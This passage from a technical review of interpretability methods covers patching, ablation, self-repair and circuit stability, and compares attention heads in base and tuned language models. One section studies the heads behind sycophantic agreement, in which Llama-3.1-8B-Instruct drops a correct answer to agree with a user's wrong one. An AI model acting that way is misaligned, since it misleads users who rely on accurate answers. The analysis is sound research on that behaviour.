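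| How the two heads combine | Inserting one signal into the corrupted run | Removing one signal from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Each adds 3 to the score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either one is enough for the full score | 1 | 0 |
| The full score needs both | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, neither head would appear to matter if ablated alone, but ablating both would remove the behaviour entirely. In the third row, neither head would appear to matter if inserted alone. A researcher who runs only ablation tests therefore can't tell a redundant head from an irrelevant one, and running only insertion tests leaves the same uncertainty about a head that needs a partner.

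*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) used both tests on a task in which a model learns a pattern from examples. The third token in a group repeats the first token under one rule and the second under the other. Without examples, Google's Gemma 2-2B followed the first rule on 1 per cent of prompts. Wessel took the outputs of 16 of the model's 208 heads from runs with ten examples and inserted them into runs with none, which raised this to 56 per cent. The same prompt produced different answers depending on which rule the examples behind the inserted outputs had followed, so those outputs were supplying the rule.

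Wessel combined the outputs of 29 attention heads into a single vector that represented the rule. Adding this vector to the residual stream raised rule-following to 86 per cent. When Wessel also disabled nine later heads that retrieve the answer, rule-following fell to 13 per cent. The vector was therefore sufficient only if the rest of the model could use it, and this condition applies to every sufficiency result.

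Both terms also depend on the measure. If a patch moves a logit difference from −2 to −0.1 and the clean score is 4, the normalised effect is 0.32. But the model still assigns the wrong answer a higher logit, so the patch has no effect on accuracy. A head could therefore count as sufficient when measured by logit difference but not when measured by accuracy.

### Paths and gradients

Patching a head's output shows that the head affects the behaviour, but not which later components pass that effect on. Path patching tests one route at a time. The researcher replaces the head's output only in the input to a chosen later component and keeps the original output everywhere else.

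Merullo and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the answer. They first looked for heads whose output affects the logits directly, and found the movers. They then patched the movers' query inputs to see which earlier heads determine where the movers attend. Repeating this step produces a circuit, in which each connection has a direction and enters a later head through its query, key or value. They patched only connections between attention heads and let the feed-forward blocks recompute their outputs, so a connection between two heads in their circuit may pass through a feed-forward block.

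Testing every connection separately is expensive. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how quickly the score changes as each activation changes:

$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{score}}{\partial a}$$

According to Wu, Tonin and Cevher, a version that scores connections needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts. Exact patching would need separate runs for each connection.

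Attribution patching assumes that the score changes linearly with the activation, so its estimate can fail badly if the score levels off. Suppose a score equals an activation up to a maximum of 2, and the activation is 5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Changing the activation from 5 to 0 lowers the score by 2, but the score is flat at 5, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both zero. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two states. Here the gradient is 1 between 0 and 2 and 0 between 2 and 5, so it averages 0.4, and multiplying by the change of 5 gives the correct drop of 2. Attribution patching is best used for choosing which components to test exactly.

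### Why a head attended where it did

Patching can identify a head that contributes to a behaviour without explaining why the head attended to a particular token. This limitation is important when studying tuning, which can change where a head attends just by changing the output of earlier components.

The matching score can reveal the source, because the query and the key each come from a residual stream that is itself a sum. If the stream at the current token is $\sum_a x_a$ and the stream at the earlier token is $\sum_b y_b$, then

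$$q \cdot k = \sum_a \sum_b x_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, y_b$$

Each term pairs one part of the current token's state with one part of the earlier token's state. In the "Do not enter" example, the head at "enter" gave "not" a score of 2. Of that, 1.7 might come from pairing a "verb" signal at "enter" with a "negation" signal at "not", and 0.3 from all the other terms. If tuning raised the score to 3, the same breakdown would show which term had grown.

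*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) applied this decomposition to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break an internal state into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. In the paper's example, the prompt mentions visits to an Aunt Sally and breaks off in its second sentence, just after the word "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". Earlier analysis had shown that the model attended to "Sally" and copied it, but not why it attended there. The decomposition suggested that the relevant heads attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

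Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads used them to calculate attention. The heads could still copy whatever they attended to. The model stopped answering "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. This is much stronger evidence than the decomposition alone because the researchers changed a specific input to the attention calculation and the answer changed as predicted.

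Breaking down one score doesn't fully explain the attention weight, because a token can also gain attention when other tokens' scores fall. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this and say that finding the important inhibitory effects still takes manual inspection. The features may also leave part of the score unexplained, and the method in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) measures how much.

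A different method includes the softmax in the calculation. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) extended the approach from *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025). They split each earlier component's output into directions that a head's queries or keys can detect, ranked these signals by their estimated effect on the attention weight itself, and removed them one by one until the weight fell below a threshold. On indirect object identification in Gemma-2 2B, the resulting circuits averaged 87 components, compared with 688 for the original method.

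These circuits explain why heads attend where they do, but a signal can change a head's attention without changing the model's answer. Franco and colleagues tested for this separately by removing some of the signals and measuring task performance, which often changed.

### When the model compensates for an ablation

McGrath and colleagues compared ablation with direct logit attribution in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using factual prompts such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For most prompts and layers, ablation gave smaller effects than direct logit attribution. They had expected larger effects, since removing a component should also disrupt the later components that use its output.

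This happened because later parts of the model compensated. When McGrath and colleagues disabled the attention heads in layer 18 on one prompt, those in layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues call the increased contribution from later attention layers the Hydra effect. Its cause is unclear. The model's developers hadn't randomly disabled parts of it during training, a practice that teaches some networks to cope with missing parts.

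Rushing and Nanda measured the same thing for single heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many late-layer heads across several families of models. It was rarely complete, and for the same head it varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, the model did better without the head.

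Perhaps 30 per cent of the self-repair came from the rescaling step before the output. Removing a head's contribution tends to shrink the residual stream, so the model divides the stream by a smaller number, which amplifies whatever is left. This can happen without any other head compensating for the missing one. Ablation can therefore considerably change the rescaling, which direct logit attribution treats as fixed.

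Self-repair could mislead a comparison of base and tuned models. Suppose a head does the same thing in both models, but tuning has weakened the later heads that compensate when it is ablated. Ablating the head would then do more damage in the tuned model, and it would look as if tuning had made the head itself more important.

Researchers can check for this by measuring how later components' direct contributions change after an ablation. They can also hold later components at their original values so that the ablation doesn't affect them. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads to change the answer in the "Aunt Sally" experiment. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many.

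Ablating heads in groups can reveal redundancy that single ablations miss, but there are too many groups to test them all. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs, and redundancy may involve more than two heads. Researchers therefore choose groups using other evidence, such as similar attention patterns, and may miss redundant heads whose patterns differ.

### How the corrupted prompt affects the result

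Zhang and Nanda compared two common ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds random noise to the model's initial vectors for the key words. The other replaces those words with similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". On some tasks, the two methods identified different components.

Replacement and noise gave the most clearly different results on a task in which GPT-2 small reads "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 45. Zhang and Nanda describe the two sets of heads as mostly disjoint. Measured by logit difference, replacement identified five heads and noise identified eight, with three in common. Replacement was better at recovering heads that earlier work had identified by more careful methods. The size of the disagreement depends on the task, however. On indirect object identification, the two methods gave almost identical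 results, with seven heads in common and one more identified only with noise.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways that have little to do with the missing information. On clean prompts, mover heads gave the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention. After noise, they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the inhibition heads' values fully recovered the score after a word replacement, but only about half of it after noise. This is good evidence for using replacement where a suitable word exists, as Zhang and Nanda recommend.

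The choice of which words to replace matters even more in this case. In the main experiment, Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer became "John". Patching then identified five heads that helped the answer, only one of them a mover. When they instead replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with unrelated names, patching identified all three movers and none of the inhibition heads. The two sets of helpful heads had only one head in common.

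These results don't contradict each other, because changing which name occurs twice reveals the heads that carry information about the repetition, while changing the names themselves reveals the heads that carry the names. Researchers face the same choice when they study a trained behaviour. In the earlier example of a model that advises people to see a doctor, replacing "headache" with "casserole" can reveal which heads detect a medical topic, but replacing it with "rash" can't, because the question is still medical. A list of important heads is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports what the corrupted prompt changed.

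### Is there one circuit to find?

The circuit found may change with the sample of prompts, even when the way of corrupting them is fixed. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this in GPT-2 small and in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B. For each task, they bootstrapped 100 new datasets by sampling prompts from the original with replacement, then searched for a circuit using each one. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

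The average overlap was 0.561, which means that two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. The Llama models gave less stable circuits than GPT-2 small, and instruction tuning made no significant difference to stability. If two samples of prompts give circuits with an overlap of 0.56 in one model, a similar overlap between the circuits of a base model and its tuned version is no evidence that tuning changed anything.

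Some of the variation comes from real differences between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues calculated exact effects in GPT-2 small, a connection's effect typically varied across prompts by about half its average. With a gradient-based estimate, the variation often exceeded the average, so the approximation was adding noise. Selecting which connections to keep adds further variation, because a small change in a score near the cut-off can add or remove a connection.

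The search settings also affected which circuit was found. For the instruction-tuned Llama on the task with years, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave one of 10. The two circuits shared about three connections, an overlap of 0.086. The maximum possible overlap for circuits of these sizes is 0.36, so the disagreement was large even allowing for their difference in size.

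Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability, which means that even unlimited data can't single out one circuit. For example, with the two redundant heads in the earlier table, a circuit with only the first head reproduces the behaviour, as does a circuit with only the second, and more prompts won't help to choose between them. Instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it, because a better method or more data might reduce the variation.

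Wu, Tonin and Cevher show that a better method reduces some of this instability. Researchers usually apply integrated gradients to circuits by multiplying the average gradient by the total change in an activation. Their method instead weights the gradient at each step by how far the activation moved during that step. The resulting circuits were at least as stable under resampling as the standard method's, and often more stable, and they reproduced the model's behaviour about as well.

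But they also found that models use different circuits for different sentence templates. In GPT-2 small, on a subject-verb agreement task, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Averaging over both groups would give a circuit that describes neither. They doubt that researchers can ever find a complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. Their evidence, which comes from small models and a few artificial tasks, is too limited to support that conclusion, but it is a good reason to distrust a circuit from a single template. Méloux and colleagues found paraphrasing less disruptive on two other tasks, with an average circuit overlap of 0.799, so the problem probably varies by task.

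Other results support localisation. Merullo and colleagues compared indirect object identification with a task in which GPT-2 Medium has to name the colour of an object from a list. Of the 32 important heads in the two circuits, 25 belonged to both. On the colour task, the inhibition heads were active but gave a noisy signal, and the model was right only 49.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers adjusted four heads to behave as they would in the other task, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, and later heads responded as expected from the circuit. Such a specific repair would probably not have worked if the circuit were an accident of sampling.

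Wessel likewise found that, in Gemma, four or five of the top five heads in two of the circuit's three stages stayed the same when the number of examples in the prompt increased by one step. These studies compare heads, whereas Méloux and colleagues compare connections, and a head can remain important while its connections vary. Méloux and colleagues also note that their measure gives every connection equal weight, so there might be a stable core among less important connections that vary. Franco and colleagues similarly found that models reused many of the same components in different languages, but the signals passing between them often differed.

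If the result survives resampling, it seems reasonable to say that particular heads matter for a particular kind of prompt. Claims to have found *the* circuit for a behaviour are much harder to defend. Some researchers are trying to build stability into the circuit search itself. *Certified Circuits* (2026), for example, aims to guarantee that a circuit's structure stays the same under limited changes to the dataset.

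### Controls

Disabling almost any part of a network may do some damage, so the effect of disabling the chosen heads should be compared with the effect of disabling others. On the colour task, Merullo and colleagues identified three heads that seemed to carry information about which object the question asks about. When they stopped these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35 per cent, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing among the three colours. When they did the same to three random heads from the same layers, accuracy was 49.9 per cent. Matching the layers matters because removing heads at different depths can do different amounts of damage.

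A test that inserts a signal into a model needs a control signal of the same size. When Wessel added random vectors with the same length as the vector that represented the rule, the model followed the rule on only 0.5 per cent of prompts. This rules out the possibility that any large enough disturbance would have produced the effect.

Testing many heads can also produce false positives. If none of a model's 1,024 heads had any effect, testing each at the usual 5 per cent level would still flag about 51. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.005 per cent here, corrects for this but can miss real effects. Another option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. Franco and colleagues held this rate to 5 per cent when testing whether automatically written descriptions of 13,406 signals in GPT-2 small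 were better than chance, and 63 per cent passed. Wessel selected heads with a permutation test, which compares the observed effect with the effects that appear after randomly shuffling the experimental conditions.

Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average across heads. If the effects followed a bell curve, this rule would select six or seven of GPT-2 small's 144 heads even if none of them mattered. Almost all the heads they found on indirect object identification belonged to a circuit known from other work, so chance probably doesn't explain that result. A new behaviour in a tuned model may have no known circuit to compare with.

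The heads with the largest measured effects are likely to be ones whose effects the sample exaggerated by chance. Researchers should therefore select heads on one set of prompts and measure their effects on another. The second set should also vary the phrasing, because prompts built from the same template test only whether the result holds for new words.

For circuits, Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 bootstrap samples and suggest an average overlap above 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. The average circuit in their own bootstrap tests was unstable by this standard. They also recommend varying the search settings and the corruption, and reporting what changes.

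Finally, most of these methods score only one token, while most behaviours that alignment training produces unfold over a whole reply. A patch might raise the logit of "Sorry" at the start of an answer, but "Sorry" could begin either a refusal or an expression of sympathy. The model might also begin to refuse and then answer anyway. A researcher can check by keeping the intervention in place while the model writes complete replies, then having raters judge them without knowing which came from the altered model. The test should also include replies to unrelated requests, because an intervention that stops a model from refusing may have left it unable to write coherent text.

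## Whether tuned models use the same attention heads as their base models

Running the same patching or ablation test on every head of a base model and its tuned version can show three patterns, which we'll call reuse, amplification and recruitment. In reuse, the heads that matter in the base model matter just as much in the tuned one. In amplification, those same heads have stronger effects after tuning. In recruitment, heads that did little for the task in the base model become important. If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right and alignment training mainly teaches format and style, recruitment should be rare.

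"The same head" again means the head in the same place in both models. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) reports that matching heads by place works well even between models tuned on different datasets, although two matched heads may not do the same thing.

Amplification and recruitment are easy to confuse because researchers often list only the heads whose effects exceed a cut-off (say, 0.05).

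| Head | Effect in base model | Effect in tuned model | On the base list | On the tuned list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.20 | 0.26 | yes | yes |
| Q | 0.04 | 0.052 | no | yes |
| R | 0 | 0.06 | no | yes |

Only head R is a case of recruitment. Q also looks new, but its effect grew by 30 per cent, as P's did. Comparing the effects of all the heads avoids mistaking Q for a recruited head. On a plot of tuned effects against base effects, reused heads fall along a line with a slope of 1, and amplified heads fall along a steeper line. Recruited heads lie away from both lines because their base effects are near zero and their tuned effects are large.

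### Entity tracking in LLaMA-7B

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of this kind in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, using models from 2023. They studied entity tracking, the ability to keep track of facts about the things in a text. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and end with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14 per cent of the time.

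One study compared LLaMA-7B with three models tuned from it. Vicuna-7B was tuned on conversations shared by users. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were tuned on synthetic arithmetic problems, which made them much better at tracking which objects are in which boxes. Goat was tuned with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, while FLoat's training changed the original weights.

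Prakash and colleagues first looked for the circuit in LLaMA-7B, using path patching to work backwards from the answer. They began with 90 heads and removed those that contributed little, which left 72 heads in four groups. Information passes through the groups in this order:

1. Five "structure reader" heads act where the box's label appears in the list, and gather information from that part of the list.
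2. Twenty "position detector" heads act at the label in the question, and read what the structure readers wrote.
3. Seven "position transmitter" heads carry the result to the last token.
4. Forty "value fetcher" heads, also at the last token, use this information in their queries to attend to the right object, then copy it to the output.

The circuit counts a head separately at each token position, so a few heads belong to more than one group.

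This path mostly carries the object's place in the list. Suppose the model reads that a document, a pot and a cross are in Boxes X, Y and Z, and is asked about Box X. The researchers insert head outputs from another prompt, which has different objects and labels and asks about the third box. If those heads carry a position, the model should answer "cross", the third object in its own list. By this test, 14 of the 20 position detectors and five of the seven position transmitters carried positions. The role of the structure readers remained unclear, and they are named only for where they attend.

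Prakash and colleagues then tested the LLaMA circuit in the tuned models. They replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with that head's average output, left the feed-forward blocks unchanged, and measured accuracy on 500 prompts. Faithfulness is this accuracy divided by the full model's accuracy.

| Model | Tuned on | Full-model accuracy | Accuracy with the LLaMA circuit | Faithfulness |
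|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | (base model) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, without LoRA | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size had an accuracy of 0.01 or less, so these particular heads matter in all four models. In Goat, the circuit alone does better than the full LLaMA-7B model, which suggests that tuning strengthened it. But the circuit accounts for only 0.07 of Goat's 0.16 gain in accuracy. The test also used Goat's own feed-forward blocks, which may account for some of the improvement.

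Prakash and colleagues also searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat directly. They found a circuit of 175 heads in each and concluded that training had added components, which could explain the rest of the gain. The difference in size from LLaMA's circuit is weak evidence for this, because the researchers chose how many heads to start with. They started from 90 in LLaMA and 200 in each arithmetic-tuned model, and pruning removed only a modest share in all three.

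According to the paper, the larger circuits are "approximately" supersets of the original. The overlaps it reports for each group of heads add up to 54, so Goat's circuit contains 54 of the original 72 heads. Of the 18 missing heads, 13 are value fetchers.

In an appendix, Prakash and colleagues report that LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.77 when they ran it with only the heads in Goat's circuit. They suspect that some of the ablated heads had been working against the right answer. Whatever the reason, Goat's larger set of heads could already do the task well in the base model, before any arithmetic training. Many of the apparently new heads may therefore resemble Q in the invented example.

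Neither search found every head that can contribute to the task. LLaMA's accuracy fell to 0.19 after the researchers removed all 40 of its value fetchers, while FLoat's was still 0.51 after they removed all 68 of its own. Other heads must have performed part of the task, perhaps only because the usual ones were missing, as in the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured.

### Cross-model activation patching

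To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching, which uses two models and one prompt instead of the usual one model and two prompts. The researcher runs the tuned model and saves a component's output, then runs the base model with that output in place of its own. The result is the share of the gap between the two models' scores that the patch recovers. For LLaMA and Goat, a patch that raised accuracy from 0.66 to 0.74 would recover half the gap. The method works only if both models represent information in a compatible way, because otherwise the base model's later layers couldn't use the patched output.

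The models were compatible. Inserting the outputs of the value fetchers from Goat or FLoat into LLaMA raised its accuracy to that of the tuned model, and inserting those of the position transmitters also raised it substantially. Prakash and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to better handling of positions, which lets the value fetchers find the right object more often.

The value-fetcher result is less informative than it looks. These heads write the chosen object into the last token's residual stream, so copying their outputs from Goat into LLaMA comes close to giving LLaMA the answer that Goat chose. We would expect full recovery even if training had changed only earlier components and left the value fetchers' weights unchanged.

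The position-transmitter result is more informative because LLaMA's own value fetchers still had to find the object, and they did so more accurately when they received Goat's or FLoat's position signal. At least part of the improvement must therefore come from the position transmitters or from something before them.

The results above all concern arithmetic training. Vicuna is the only model in the study tuned on conversations, and its accuracy was 0.67 against LLaMA's 0.66. With 500 prompts, that difference is well within sampling error. The study therefore shows that conversational tuning preserved a circuit for an ability that it didn't noticeably change. This is a clear case of reuse, but it doesn't show what happens to the heads behind a behaviour that alignment training does change.

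### User opinions in Llama-3.1-8B

Sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user has stated a wrong one, comes closer to such a behaviour. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that carry the user's opinion and checked whether the base model already had them.

Chen and colleagues' main experiment tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four-choice science questions. The first prompt contained only the question, and the second added a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)", where B is wrong. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly without the opinion but incorrectly with it. A third prompt contained no opinion but swapped the letters of two choices, so that the right answer moved from, say, D to B. A head that carries the opinion should matter when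 the opinion changes the answer but not when the swapped letters do, whereas a head that retrieves the answer should matter in both cases.

Chen and colleagues patched individual heads at the last token and found two kinds of head. From layer 17 onwards, a head's effect when the prompt contained an opinion closely predicted its effect when the letters were swapped. Several layers earlier, other heads had a large effect only when the prompt contained an opinion. Replacing the outputs of the four strongest of these with their outputs from the prompt without an opinion reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100 to 13.5 per cent.

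The early heads seem to carry a reference to the user's preferred answer, which later heads use to look that answer up. Eight of the ten strongest early heads were the same when the opinion described the answer without using any of its words. When the researchers moved a head's output to an unrelated question, an early head raised the probability of the original wrong answer only about a fifth as much as a late head did, as we would expect if the early head carried a reference to something in the original prompt.

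Chen and colleagues repeated the patching on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B.

| Comparison of base and tuned models | Late answer heads | Early opinion heads |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the top ten of both models | 9 | 7 |
| Correlation between effects | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Slope of tuned effects against base effects | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest | about 0.118 in both | 0.051 in base, 0.116 in tuned |

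The late heads are a very clear case of reuse. The early heads also existed before tuning. The two lists of ten share seven heads, while two random sets of ten from the 544 heads in layers 0 to 16 would share about 0.2 on average. But the early heads' effects grew, so the paper concludes that post-training amplified the components that carry an opinion.

It is harder to say how much the early heads' effects grew. The rise from 0.051 to 0.116 probably overstates the change in a typical early head, because Chen and colleagues picked the ten heads by their effect in the tuned model, which favours heads whose tuned effects were high by chance. If the fitted line passes near the origin, a slope of 1.33 would raise an average base effect of 0.051 only to about 0.068. Some amplification still seems likely, because the slope doesn't depend on which ten heads the researchers chose, and random error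 in the base model's effects would tend to lower it.

Each effect is also a share of the model's own logit gap between the prompts with and without an opinion. If a head restores 0.2 logits of a 4-logit gap, its effect is 0.05. If tuning halves the gap and the head still restores 0.2 logits, its effect doubles to 0.10. Reporting the change in logits as well would show whether this happened.

### The two models read different prompts

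A bigger difficulty is that the two checkpoints were given different prompts. The base model has no chat template, so Chen and colleagues gave it a plain passage to complete, but they kept the template for the tuned model. For both models, they also changed the wording of the opinion from "I believe" to "The answer is (B)," because "I believe" makes sense only if the model distinguishes the user from itself.

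The wrong answer therefore appeared in a user message, and the tuned model answered as the assistant. The base model had to complete "The answer is (" after the sentence "The answer is (B).", and the same person could have written both. Repeating a letter from one's own previous sentence is a different task from agreeing with someone else. It may depend less on the opinion heads, which would make their effects smaller in the base model even if training had not changed the heads.

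The late heads are a partial control. Their effects were nearly identical in the two formats, so the template doesn't increase the measured effect of every head. But Chen and colleagues measured those effects with the swapped letters, where neither prompt contains an opinion, so the template may still change how the tuned model treats opinions in particular.

If the tuned model's early heads still had stronger effects than the base model's when the tuned model was also run on the plain passage, the template couldn't be the reason. If the difference disappeared, the heads might be responding to the marked change of speaker, and tuning might have done little more than teach the model what the markers mean. Without that test, the overlap between the lists of early heads is better established than the amplification, because a difference in format would be more likely to reduce the overlap than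 to create it.

Chen and colleagues compared the checkpoints only on questions usable for both, so the result concerns how the opinion reaches the answer when each model gives in. It doesn't show whether tuning made Llama more sycophantic or, if it did, whether the stronger opinion heads were the cause.

### Instructions and demonstrations

Most obviously, tuning teaches models to follow instructions. A user can specify a task with an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city", or with demonstrations, such as "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago". In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) asked whether both kinds of prompt rely on the same attention heads, and whether tuning affects this.

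They used function vectors, a method other researchers had developed for demonstrations. For each head, they averaged its output over prompts that specify a task, inserted the average into a prompt that doesn't, and measured the rise in the probability of the right answer. For demonstrations, the uninformative prompt paired the same examples with shuffled answers. For instructions, it replaced the instruction with unrelated text or an instruction for another task. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the 20 highest-scoring heads. In the best models, adding an instruction's function vector to a prompt without an instruction raised accuracy from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent.

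Instructions and demonstrations mostly depended on different heads. The two lists of 20 heads shared seven in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B, in both the base and tuned versions. In the shared heads, the outputs for instructions and demonstrations were about as similar before tuning as after. Davidson and colleagues conclude that tuning doesn't seem to adapt the demonstration heads.

The average depth of the heads that appeared only on the instruction list did change. In the base models, these heads were on average several layers deeper than the demonstration heads. In the tuned models, the average depths were almost the same. A head can't move to another layer, so the list must have included different heads after tuning. Tuning may have recruited earlier heads, strengthened some earlier heads enough to bring them into the top 20, or weakened some later ones. The average depth can't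 distinguish between these cases.

The scores below come from the paper's appendices. Each is the average rise, in percentage points, in the probability of the right answer when the researchers insert the output of one of the 20 heads.

| | Instruction heads, base | Instruction heads, tuned | Demonstration heads, base | Demonstration heads, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.36 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 2.56 |
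| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 | 0.67 | 1.36 | 1.47 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction heads' scores more than doubled while the demonstration heads' scores barely rose, as we'd expect if tuning mainly affected how the model handles instructions. In Llama-3.2-3B, both sets of scores nearly doubled. This may be because the tuned model is more confident in its answers generally, which raises scores based on probability. Each model also has its own list of 20 heads, so part of the increase may come from different heads entering the list.

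In Llama-3.1, demonstration heads scored 4.8 times as high as instruction heads before tuning and 2.2 times as high afterwards. The ratio stayed at 3.8 in Llama-2-7B and rose from 2.1 to 2.7 in OLMo-2, an earlier generation of the Allen Institute's open models. Tuning can therefore strengthen instruction heads relative to demonstration heads, but it doesn't do so reliably.

Davidson and colleagues also added the instruction function vector from each tuned model to the residual stream of the corresponding base model. This closely resembles cross-model activation patching, but it leaves the heads' own outputs in place. In three base models, accuracy on prompts without instructions rose almost to the level that the same vector produced in the tuned model. In the Llama-3.2 models, the vector had little effect or made the result slightly worse.

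Where the transfer worked, the base model's later layers could already carry out the task once they had the signal. This suggests that tuning made the model better at producing the signal from the instruction, while the later processing that leads to the answer stayed largely the same. In OLMo-2, instruction vectors became more effective after supervised tuning and again after preference optimisation, but changed little after the final stage of reinforcement learning.

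Davidson and colleagues added every vector about a third of the way through the network, which suited some models better than others. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, they added it after layer 11, but instruction vectors worked best after layer 15. The choice of layer therefore explains some of the apparent weakness of the base model's own vector. The overall pattern stayed the same when they used the best layer for each model.

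### Retrieval heads

Some attention heads specialise in finding a passage in a long text and copying it into the answer. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) called these retrieval heads and compared them in base and chat models. They hid an unrelated sentence, the needle, in a long document and asked the model about it. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it appears to copy. A token counts as copied if it is both the next token of the answer and the one the head attends to most.

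Wu, Wang and colleagues scored the attention heads in Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Qwen1.5-14B, and in the versions that the models' developers had trained for chat with supervised tuning and RLHF. Only 3 to 6 per cent of heads scored above 0.1, the cut-off for a retrieval head. Within each family, the correlation between the heads' scores in the base model and the chat version was above 0.8. Between families it was below 0.1, as expected, because a head in Mistral has no connection to the head with the same number in Qwen.

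This correlation is strong evidence that the same heads handle retrieval after chat tuning, but it doesn't show whether tuning amplified their scores. The correlation would be 1 even if tuning had doubled every head's score.

The retrieval score also measures only where a head attends. Wu, Wang and colleagues tested separately whether models depend on these heads by disabling them. Disabling the top 50, about 5 per cent of all heads, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50, while disabling random heads lowered scores much less. These models therefore depend on their retrieval heads, but the comparison of base and chat models covers only attention.

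Recent work suggests that other kinds of training also preserve most retrieval heads. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed a model through further pretraining on long texts. Of the 30 strongest retrieval heads, 24 stayed in the top 30 through the first 20 billion tokens, and more than 93 per cent stayed from each later checkpoint to the next. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) reports that small models had an average of four retrieval heads after pretraining and seven after continued training, including all the original ones. The three additional heads may already have been close to the cut-off for counting as retrieval heads.

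Researchers can also train models specifically to strengthen retrieval heads. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) used preference training in which the rejected responses came from a model with its retrieval heads disabled. The average retrieval score rose from 0.017 to 0.020 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only from 0.020 to 0.021 in Qwen3-8B.

### Reuse, amplification or recruitment?

| Result | Training | Best supported |
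|---|---|---|
| Entity tracking in Vicuna | conversations | reuse |
| Entity tracking in Goat and FLoat | arithmetic | amplification, perhaps some recruitment |
| Late answer heads in Llama-3.1-8B | instruction tuning | reuse |
| Early opinion heads in Llama-3.1-8B | instruction tuning | amplification, if the prompt format isn't the cause |
| Demonstration heads | instruction tuning | mostly reuse, with higher scores in Llama-3.2-3B |
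| Instruction heads | instruction tuning | amplification or recruitment |
| Retrieval heads in Mistral and Qwen1.5 | chat tuning | reuse or amplification |

Alignment training seems to leave unchanged the heads that retrieve an answer or copy a passage. Pretraining already favors these heads, and a chat model uses them for much the same purpose. The changes appear in heads that carry information about the user's request or beliefs, which fits what the training is meant to teach. The evidence comes from a few models of modest size, mostly from the Llama family, so this pattern could easily change as researchers test others.

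Recruitment has the weakest support. The best candidates are the instruction heads in earlier layers of Davidson and colleagues' tuned models, but a modest strengthening of existing heads could also explain this shift in depth. To demonstrate recruitment, a study would have to show that a head has almost no effect in the base model, across several phrasings and prompt formats, and a clear effect after tuning. Some researchers do report newly emerging heads after reasoning-only training, but alignment training may differ in this respect.

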